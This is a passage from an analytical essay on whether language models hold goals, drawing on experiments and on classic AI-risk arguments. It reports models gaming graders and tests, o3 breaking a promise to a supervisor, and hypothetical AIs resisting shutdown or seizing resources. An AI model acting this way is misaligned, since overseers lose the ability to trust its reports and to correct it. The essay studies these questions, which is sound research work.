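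Rajcic and Søgaard's question about granularity also applies to these tests. A model that chooses to save a child from a terminal illness over saving an AI's weights from deletion may value the child's life, or it may prefer whatever answer people would approve of. Both goals predict the same choice, so a test could distinguish them only in a situation where they conflict.

### Taking up a goal and holding one

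A model takes up a goal when it works towards a goal that its input supplies. Similarly, someone who agrees to help a friend look for lost keys takes up the goal of finding them, and may have no interest in keys the next day. A model holds a goal when it pursues the same goal across many inputs that do not supply it. This is agency in the sense of having persistent goals.

The block and maze experiments show that language models can adopt goals from a prompt, but not that they have goals of their own, because the prompt always named the tower to build or the square to reach. Taking the useless key is the closest the model came to pursuing a goal that nobody assigned, but it usually ignored the key when taking it required a detour, and the prompt had drawn attention to keys.

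Critics of goal-based definitions can accept all of this. Barak's forklift also does what its driver wants, and premise 3 of the objection denies only that next-token predictors have goals of their own. But the experiments support the earlier point that a system can achieve a goal without holding it, so they help defenders of goal-based definitions more than evidence that the models held a goal would have.

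The preference tests come closer to showing that a model has preferences of its own, since the prompt did not say which event was better. GPT-4o's rankings were stable across languages and settings, as one would expect if it had such preferences. But the answers changed with the character the model played, and the test did not measure whether the model would act to bring about the event it ranked highest.

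Could more observation of behaviour settle the question? Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that there are limits, even for a perfectly rational agent whose goal is known. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and observers know exactly how patients with different blood pressure respond to each. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at the same level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data, but they disagree about what will happen:

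| | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model of the disease | 20% | 80% |
| Second model of the disease | 80% | 40% |

An AI will choose treatment 1 if it believes the first model and treatment 0 if it believes the second, and its earlier behaviour doesn't show which one it believes. If the AI knows that something about the patients has changed, but neither it nor the observers know how, past behaviour does not rule out any choice. The same is true if the AI's real goal may differ from the recorded one in unknown ways. For instance, it might be pursuing its own idea of health instead of the measurement doctors use.

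Bellot and colleagues prove what observers can rule out with certainty. Among the explanations that remain, observers can still find one much simpler and so more probable, as Orseau and colleagues do. Bellot and colleagues' theorems also show that observers can rule out more if they have seen the agent in several environments, each deliberately changed in a different way. A good test of whether a model holds a goal should therefore vary the situation much more than any of these experiments did.

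### What a decisive test would vary

Training is the most important thing to vary. Testing the objection to goal-based definitions requires evidence about base models, but GPT-OSS-20B, the eight models in the block experiments and the models that Mazeika and colleagues list had all been post-trained. If one of them had a goal, these experiments could not show whether it came from learning to predict.

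Some developers now publish a model's weights after each stage of training, which makes the comparison possible. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, uses several such model families. In one, OLMo 3 7B, the same base model is the starting point for a conversational model, a model trained to reason at length, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating good answers. Testing all four models for the same goal would show which kind of training produced it.

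*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people, by measuring how far a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question shifts a model's own answer. Base models already gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor or the user than to one from a stranger whom the prompt called unreliable. The difference was about one logit, which multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7. In several model families, post-training increased the effect of suggestions from the professor and the user to between two and four logits above that of a bare mention of the answer, but in the Llama 3.1 family the effect hardly changed.

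A base model's tendency to defer to people could be an accurate prediction of how people behave, rather than an early form of a goal of pleasing them. People in ordinary text defer to professors more than to unreliable strangers, and a good predictor has to learn that. Finding the tendency before post-training is therefore only a first step toward showing that the model has such a goal.

Preference tests are harder to interpret with base models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares models' answers to survey questions with those of real people. At every size tested in the Qwen3 family, the base model matched the spread of human opinion better than its post-trained version did. Yet the largest base model's answers were almost evenly spread over the options, possibly because it was responding to where each option appeared in the list.

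A model that reproduces the opinions of many people can also look incoherent when none of those people is. Suppose a base model answers as one of three kinds of people, each equally often:

- the first prefers a kayak to a horse and a horse to a parrot;
- the second prefers a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak;
- the third prefers a parrot to a kayak and a kayak to a horse.

The model will then choose the kayak over the horse two times in three, the horse over the parrot two times in three, and the parrot over the kayak two times in three. These choices form a cycle even though each person the model imitates is consistent. Researchers would therefore have to fix the character before testing a base model for coherence, and the test would then mostly measure that character.

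A better test would start with a candidate goal and look for it where nothing in the prompt suggests it. The useless key could be developed into such a test. The prompts would set various tasks, in stories, software logs and business letters as well as games, and none would say that keys matter. The possible explanations would then predict different behaviour:

| What the tester changes | The model only takes up goals from prompts | It has a habit learned from text | It holds the goal of collecting keys |
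|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of text | Ignores keys in all of them | Takes keys mainly in texts like games | Takes keys in all of them |
| How much a detour for the key harms the assigned task | Avoids any harmful detour | Makes detours about as often as people in similar texts | Makes detours until the cost is too high |
| How one picks up a key | Pays no attention | Tends to keep using the familiar way | Finds the new way |
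| The character the model plays | Changes its goals with the prompt | Takes keys if that character would | Takes keys whoever it plays |

No single test would settle whether a model pursues a goal. Many texts contain characters who find a new way when the old one fails, so a model with no goal of its own could pass the third test by writing such a character. The last test is the most informative for a base model because, on the simulator view, a base model should have no goal that survives every change of character. A model that had a goal might also hide it if it recognised the test, so a negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one.

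For base models, the goal that matters most is accurate prediction over the long run. A researcher could look for it using the weather diary, in which half the entries begin with the easily predicted "Rain again". They could train a small model on such diaries, have it write new ones at a temperature of 1, and count how many entries begin with "Rain". If well over half did, and the proportion was just as high when the easy entries began with "Sun" or "Snow" instead, that would be some evidence of a long-run goal, provided the researcher could rule out simpler causes such as a tendency to repeat earlier entries. The experiment could not detect a goal of predicting only the current token, because a model with that goal and a model with no goal would both write "Rain" half the time.

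## What reinforcement learning adds to a predictor

Most AI systems in use have gone through post-training, so evidence about base models cannot settle whether these systems have goals. Reinforcement learning matters most here because it scores a model's own attempts at a task instead of its predictions of existing text.

### From predicting text to scoring attempts

An attempt at a task can include pages of reasoning and many actions, such as commands to a computer. A grader, usually a program, scores the result. The training algorithm then compares each score with the average for that task and adjusts the model's weights so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

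The Two Coins Game, in which a player guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads, shows how this differs from prediction. A network first gives each option i a raw score, which it then turns into a probability pᵢ. One small step of training changes the raw score in proportion to

qᵢ − pᵢ for log loss on records of past tosses

pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄) for reinforcement learning on the model's own guesses

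where qᵢ is how often i occurs in the records, rᵢ is the average reward for guessing i, and r̄ is the average reward over all the model's guesses. Suppose the model already gives 0, 1 and 2 heads their true chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Log loss then changes nothing. But guessing 1 wins half the time, while the model's guesses win only 3/8 of the time on average, so reinforcement learning makes 1 more likely until the model almost always guesses it. Earlier, somebody else's code had to turn the predictions into a winning guess. Now the network's weights contain that rule, and its probabilities no longer report the odds.

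Reinforcement learning also makes an output more or less likely based on rewards that come later in the attempt. In the weather diary, entries beginning with "Rain" were easier to predict, but log loss on fixed text never rewarded the model for writing "Rain". If the model wrote its own diary and was rewarded for text it could predict well, training would make it write "Rain" more often because the rest of the entry would be easier to predict.

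Reinforcement learning can produce more than the role of an agent. When a model succeeds at its training tasks, it becomes easier to predict if we assume it wants to succeed, which is agency as interpretation. Training can also favour agency as mechanism, since a model that represents what a command will do can choose a better one. But a simple habit may earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right instead.

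Persistent goals are a further step, because the score covers only one attempt and training does not directly reward plans that reach beyond it. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* argues, however, that the pressure against seeking reward beyond the current attempt may be weak, so a model that started seeking it might continue.

### Traits that spread with success

Reinforcement learning can make a behavior more common even if it didn't help earn the reward. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to fix a program and is rewarded when the tests pass. It flatters the user in 40 attempts, 30 of which pass. Of the other 60 attempts, 30 pass. If training made attempts more common in proportion to their reward, half of the next attempts would contain flattery, up from 40%, because half of the successful ones did. This would happen even if flattery didn't help fix the code and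 was just more common in careful attempts.

Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. In its simplest form,

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if it does not, w is the attempt's reward, w̄ is the average reward, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise together. Here the covariance is 0.06 and the average reward is 0.6, so the trait rises by 0.1, from 40% to 50%. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version for language models. They tested it on models trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares attempts at the same task, and its estimates closely tracked how often the traits appeared.

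A motivation can also spread in this way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" for any pattern in a model that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result. This is a weak sense of the word, since even closing every bracket the model opens could count, and the essay makes no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

Reward-seeking, in Højmark and colleagues' sense, means representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards. This motivation has an advantage because it can work on any task with a grader, whereas most tricks work on only a few tasks. Suppose each training step makes every strategy that succeeds in it 2% stronger, and reward-seeking starts out a million times weaker than a trick that works on one task. After 1,000 steps on that task, reward-seeking is still a million times weaker because both have grown equally.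 If developers instead spread the 1,000 steps evenly over ten tasks with a different trick for each, every trick grows for only 100 steps, while reward-seeking grows for all 1,000 and ends about 55 times stronger than any of the tricks.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model with a similar result, in which more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

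These predictions assume that the model tries the general strategy, since training cannot reward an attempt that never happens. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* argues that what a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. Pre-training supplies those strategies, and people disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to them.

### A selected character or a new goal-seeker

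In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say that post-training mostly selects a character the base model could already simulate, which they call the Assistant, and refines the model's picture of it. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Janus and nostalgebraist (*the void*, 2025). *LLMs roleplay characters* adds that most developers decided how the Assistant should behave and left the base model to infer what kind of person behaves that way.

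Marks and colleagues predict the effect of training on an output by asking what sort of character would produce it. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can also lead it to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. This broad change did not occur when researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, so that writing it was just following instructions.

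The Assistant's goals can also come from stories. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal, and it is hard to see how Claude's post-training could have rewarded it.

The other account says that reinforcement learning builds a system with a goal of its own, such as getting high scores. Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to push models in this direction, because tracking the grader is a good strategy under almost any scoring rule. The two accounts make different predictions:

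| Situation | Selected character | New goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards one kind of bad behaviour | The model also does other things that such a character would do | The model does it where it expects a reward |
| The training prompts ask for that behaviour | It says less about the character, so other behaviour changes less | The reward is the same, so the goal should be similar |
| The model comes to believe that graders want something else | It changes if the character would care | It changes to match |
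| Reinforcement learning continues | The character becomes more consistent | Beliefs about graders matter more |

The insecure-code results fit the first account better, but researchers produced them by training on fixed examples, which still uses log loss. The results are therefore better evidence of how a predictor generalises than of what rewards do. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran a closer test, using reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. This could be because the training gave them a better character, or because it made them goal-seekers that had learned what graders like.

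### Siding with the grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do what people intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguished between these goals by changing what models believed about the grader.

Researchers generated articles, memos and other documents about two versions of an invented world. In one, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers Python code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version, with about 4,600 documents for each preference, and then gave both copies coding tasks. The documents described only what the grader and users preferred, so the models could not simply imitate accounts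 of how other AIs had responded.

If R₁ is the share of solutions with comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the share when users prefer them, the measure is

gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. For example, shares of 80% and 50% give a gap of 1.39. The opposing preference is necessary because a model told only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing, as models did in early trials.

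To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for all three on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, which had to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader. A single positive gap is therefore weaker evidence than a change in the gap during training.

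They looked for such a change at four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each stage they trained 36 copies, covering every combination of three features of coding style, two directions of preference, and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew against each of the other three. Gaps between the other three changed comparatively little, so the later models had not just become more responsive to any preference they read about. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

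Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it could not complete the task without that tool. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
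|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

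The method also identified models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader, measured as a simple difference in the use of comprehensions, was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3's training.

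The o3 results support the second account's prediction about continued training, but they do not rule out that o3 is simulating a character. Many people in fiction and ordinary life work only for marks, and a base model can simulate them. Reinforcement learning could select such a character because it scores well. The persona selection model would then describe the characters that training can select from, and the rewards would explain why training selected this one.

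### Wrong goals and incoherent errors

If a model fails because it pursues the wrong goal, one might expect its failures to follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' errors are by running the same model on the same question at least 30 times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

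Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is 0 for a model that always chooses the same wrong option and 1 for a model whose errors come entirely from variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but noticeably more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones.

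Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure records whether outcomes repeat, which can differ from whether an aim does. Suppose a coding agent passes a certain test in a share s of its runs. Its error on that test is 1 − s, its squared bias is (1 − s)², and its variance is s(1 − s), so

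error-incoherence = s(1 − s) / (1 − s) = s

For a single test, incoherence equals the success rate. An agent that fails every time, each time for a different reason, scores 0, as if it were pursuing a wrong goal. An agent that deliberately sabotages the code in half of its runs scores 0.5.

The measure is more informative when there are several tests. Suppose two agents each pass half of two tests on average. If one passes each test half the time, its incoherence is 0.5, while if the other always passes the first and never the second, its incoherence is 0. This is why the comparison of long and short attempts is informative, since the two groups had similar scores but differed in how their failures were spread.

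The formula can be applied to the broken promises by counting a kept promise as the right answer. When o3 believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, its incoherence was 0.60 at the early stage and 0.13 at the late stage. This drop fits the idea that reinforcement learning made the failures more systematic, but with a yes-or-no outcome, incoherence automatically falls as failures become more common.

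Reward-seeking and incoherence can also occur together. Højmark and colleagues measured how far a belief shifts average behaviour, and Hägele and colleagues measured how much behaviour varies around its average. A model could strongly favour what it believes the grader rewards and still behave inconsistently in a long task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like an effort to score well.

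### Premise 3 for systems in use

Hägele and colleagues agree with the critics about base models. They describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", and add that a model has to be trained to act as an optimiser. Premise 3, that next-token predictors have no goals, is much harder to defend for models that have had this training, although they still output a probability for each possible next token.

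The premise still fails under the persona selection model. A base model's characters get their goals from the prompt, but post-training changes the weights so that the Assistant appears by default and has much the same aims in many conversations that never mention them. If agency means having persistent goals, this is at least a limited form of it, though a prompt can still make the model play another character.

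A critic can answer that these goals belong to the Assistant and that the underlying network has none. Marks and colleagues leave this open. On one view they describe, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. On another, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to further them. The critic's answer holds only if the first view is correct, and in giving it the critic concedes that the system people talk to has goals.

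The o3 experiments are also evidence of agency as mechanism. When the researchers changed what the model believed an action would earn, the model changed its action, roughly as one would expect if it selected actions for their represented consequences. Højmark and colleagues cite supporting evidence from inside a network, in work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. Steering the network's activity against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

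It is uncertain how widely these findings apply. The o3 versions had no safety training, almost all the tests involved coding, and the experiments cannot show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the findings do make premise 3 doubtful as a general claim about the systems in use. Anyone who relies on the premise for a particular system would need evidence about how that system was trained and how it behaves when its beliefs about rewards change.

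## Risk arguments that start from the definition of intelligence

Reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect AI systems with goals, however one defines intelligence. Arguments that predate today's language models seem to take the goals from the definition. They are the target of charge 5 of the objection, that only a goal-based definition justifies the step from "more intelligent" to "pursues its own goals more effectively".

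### The classic argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early argument of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal" by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He adds that he does not care what the goal is, or whether the system uses neural networks or something else.

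Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. If someone switches the robot off, it will play no more games, so it will try to stop them. More computing power would improve its play, so it will try to get more, and it may copy itself onto other machines. It will also protect its goal, because a later version with a different goal might stop playing. None of this requires the robot to fear death or dislike people. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

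Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis says that intelligence can be combined almost freely with final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis says that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, and Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. By "intelligence" he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This differs from Omohundro's definition because a system can have a skill without using it for any purpose of its own.

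The argument that people have drawn from these works runs as follows:

- A: Some future AI systems will be extremely good at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.
- B: These systems will have final goals and will use their skill to pursue them.
- C: Almost any level of skill can go with almost any final goal, so great skill does not guarantee goals that are good for people.
- D: For a wide range of final goals, survival and resources are useful means.
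- E: These systems are therefore likely to seek survival and resources, even at people's expense.

"Can achieve goals" becomes "has goals and pursues them" at step B. The steps need different kinds of agency:

| Step | Agency it needs |
|---|---|
| A | Only the role, since someone can score a system's predictions and plans |
| B | Mechanism and persistent goals |
| C | None, since it is about which combinations are possible |
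| D | None, since it is about which means are useful |
| E | Mechanism, and goals that last long enough for survival to help |

Omohundro's talk makes B true by definition, so charge 5 applies well to it. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* makes the same jump. It predicts drives in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", but begins the argument with "goal-seeking systems".

Bostrom states both theses about agents, and his subtitle limits the topic to "advanced artificial agents". He does not derive B from a definition. As Drexler objects in *The Resource Frame*, readers add B themselves when they extend Bostrom's conclusion to every intelligent system. But Bostrom makes this easy to do by describing a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. A system that could plan very well on request but had no final goal would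 not appear on the graph.

Orthogonality is also a weaker claim than people sometimes assume. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, not what is easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers of defending this modest claim and then relying on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The accusation has some merit, because E requires a claim about which goals are likely. Bostrom only guesses that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of π, would be easier to build than human-like values. This guess makes sense if programmers write the goal by hand, but it is less convincing for models that first learn from human text, where characters with human aims are far more common than characters devoted to π.

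Both authors allow exceptions to the claim that agents protect their goals. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, for example, so that others will trust it and make deals with it. The exact goal also matters. Omohundro imagines a chess robot that tries to maximise the number stored in its record of games won, which it could do by changing the number instead of playing.

### Two meanings of intelligence

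Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also think that the argument uses one word in two senses, but they suspect the word is "intelligence", not "goals". They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

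They then try using one meaning throughout. If intelligence is general, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, and one would expect a far more capable mind to be able to as well. If intelligence is only instrumental, the claim about losing control becomes doubtful. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any human, but it has no information about the world beyond the board and cannot detect that it needs electricity.

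To become dangerous, such a system would have to consider its wider situation. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this could not also question its goal. They imagine a greatly improved AlphaGo that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but cannot think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it would be capable of the first thought but not the second.

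In a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that a human can. But intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, so a more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means only "leading to fewer wins at Go" for this player, and killing everyone would not change the number of wins, it would reject the claim that killing everyone is bad.

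Häggström applies the same reasoning to reflection on goals. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, a paperclip maximiser needs a standard, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard it should usually keep its goal, but Häggström gives exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips.

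Häggström concludes that the whole argument can rely on instrumental intelligence. An example from Müller and Cannon supports this, although they intend it to show the opposite. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general does not reconsider the aim of winning the war. A system could likewise consider very unusual means without questioning its final goal.

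There may be moral truths that change the goals of anyone who fully understands them, and Häggström leaves some of that debate unsettled. Bostrom answers that a system might lack whatever faculty such understanding requires and still be excellent at planning.

So the argument does not need two meanings of "intelligence". But Häggström's defence relies heavily on B, because it is about a system that evaluates everything by its final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström replied that this would show it had a different goal all along, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier. We can redescribe any change of goal this way, just as we can find a utility function for any behaviour. The reply therefore cannot show that real systems have stable final goals, and Häggström considers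 it debatable whether even humans have them. A language model that takes up a new goal with each prompt has a stable final goal only if we count following prompts as that goal.

### Intelligence that fills no mind's place

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejects B as a general claim about intelligent systems. Models of rational agents leave out human values and limits but keep the role that a mind plays in guiding a person's decisions, which Drexler thinks makes them too narrow to describe intelligence in general. A collection of AI services might do theoretical physics, design spacecraft and develop better AI systems without any part of it resembling a mind. Engineered systems, unlike evolved minds, don't have to survive or look after themselves in the world.

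Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis against broad readings of instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a superhuman intelligence can have the goal of translating one sentence. Getting more computers or preventing a shutdown next week would not help it translate that sentence. In Drexler's view, means like these are useful only for goals of indefinite scope and duration.

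The effect of duration is easy to calculate. Suppose a chess program plays one game a day and wins half its games. There is a one-in-ten chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight, unless it skips today's game.

- If its goal is to win today's game, skipping the game gains nothing and costs its 50% chance of winning.
- If its goal is to win as many games as possible today and over the next 100 days, skipping today's game costs half a win on average. It also removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 future wins, which is worth five wins on average.

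The two programs may be equally good at chess and planning, but only the one with the longer goal has a reason to resist.

Bostrom points out that a goal can look limited when it isn't. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to check repeatedly that it has made exactly 32. But he adds the condition that checking has no relevant downside for the agent. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1 in 1,000 and each check divides it by ten. The first four checks reduce the chance of a mistake by 0.0009, 0.00009, 0.000009 and 0.0000009. If the agent treats each check as being as bad as a 0.000001 chance of failure, it will stop after three. A small downside is enough here, provided that the designers have made the agent care about it.

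Drexler's argument shows that B does not follow from high intelligence, but developers may still build systems for which B is true. In 2019, Drexler argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over a collection of services. Developers now sell such agents, so customers evidently find some value in them, although many of the tasks customers assign are limited in the way Drexler expected. People may also want agents for open-ended purposes, such as making money. Drexler gives the example of a system with internet access that developers train to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could profit by betting that prices will fall and then crashing a power grid.

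Drexler also held that rewards in reinforcement learning guide the training algorithm and are not what the trained agent values. This distinction is still useful, but the experiments in which later versions of o3 sided more with their grader suggest that training can produce agents that seek reward.

### Whether consistency leads to goals

Some writers have tried to derive B instead of assuming it. Omohundro's talk appeals to the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. By this theorem, an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Such results are called coherence theorems.

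Omohundro illustrates inconsistent preferences with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person starts in Chicago and will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city, three moves cost $30 and lead back to Chicago. Omohundro argues that economic competition and natural selection penalize such waste, but only where a rival is already exploiting it. In his account, a self-improving AI would also remove weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, if doing so did not take too many resources, and would end up behaving like the rational agent of economics.

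The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to this line of reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence by itself rules out none. The traveller might enjoy going round in circles more than any other journey, in which case the $30 is not wasted. It is wasted only if the traveller cares about where they are and not about the journey. We therefore cannot show that an agent is wasting anything without first assuming what it cares about.

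Shah's critics mostly accept that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace claims that coherence arguments imply a tendency towards goal-directed behaviour, not that they logically require it. By goal-directed behaviour, she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

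Such a force is plausible for a system that already favours some outcomes. Suppose a coding agent usually tries to make the tests pass but undoes its own work in one run out of five. If its developers or the agent itself fixed this inconsistency, the agent would become more goal-directed. It would pass more tests, and people could better predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants to pass them.

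It is harder to see how pressure toward consistency would act on a base model. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 is not paying for something and then undoing it, and if the model has no preferences about what happens in the world, a rival has nothing to exploit. Consistency can strengthen a system's existing goals but cannot give it a first one.

Even for agents with goals, the pressure to be consistent may be weak. Bostrom notes that a clever bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that guarantees they lose money. But an agent that never bets, or never meets such a bookmaker, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting every inconsistency.

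Power-seeking theorems are a more recent attempt to formalize instrumental convergence. They describe what an optimal agent would do under most of the rewards it could have. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved such theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simplified example, suppose that switching off leads to one final state, while staying on lets an agent choose among three others. If we assign four different rewards to these states at random, an optimal agent will stay on with probability 3/4, because that is the chance that the best state is one of the three. If staying on gave it a choice of 99 states, the probability would be 99/100.

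The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems do not establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. The example falls far short of that conclusion. Developers do not choose rewards at random, and they could give the highest reward for switching off on request. Staying on is also much less than taking control from people. And the example starts with an agent that already acts optimally for some reward, so it cannot show that a predictor would become one.

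### Selection for success

Training and the market give a better reason to expect B, and it doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step has a one-in-five chance of presenting an obstacle. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle will finish about 11% of such tasks (0.8^10). An agent that gets past nine obstacles out of ten will finish about 82% (0.98^10). With 50 steps, the first agent will almost never finish, while the second will still finish about 36% of the time. Training that rewards finished tasks will favour persistence, and so will customers who pay for finished tasks.

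As with reinforcement learning in general, this supports agency as interpretation and, less firmly, agency as mechanism. It is a weaker argument for persistent goals. Customers want an agent that works hard on its current task and drops earlier ones, so the market could favour systems that adopt goals easily and have none of their own. Reward-seeking could be an exception, because it is useful in many tasks.

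Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on this kind of argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Driving to the airport requires both, since the driver has to predict what other cars will do and choose turns that lead there. Very good predictors should mostly agree, because they are predicting the same world, but systems that are equally good at steering can aim for different outcomes.

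A base model could be very intelligent by the predictive half of this definition without steering anything. "Steering" also has the ambiguity that causes trouble for goal-based definitions. It can mean being able to reach a destination someone else chooses or heading for one's own. If the book relied on the definition to move from one meaning to the other, charge 5 would apply to it.

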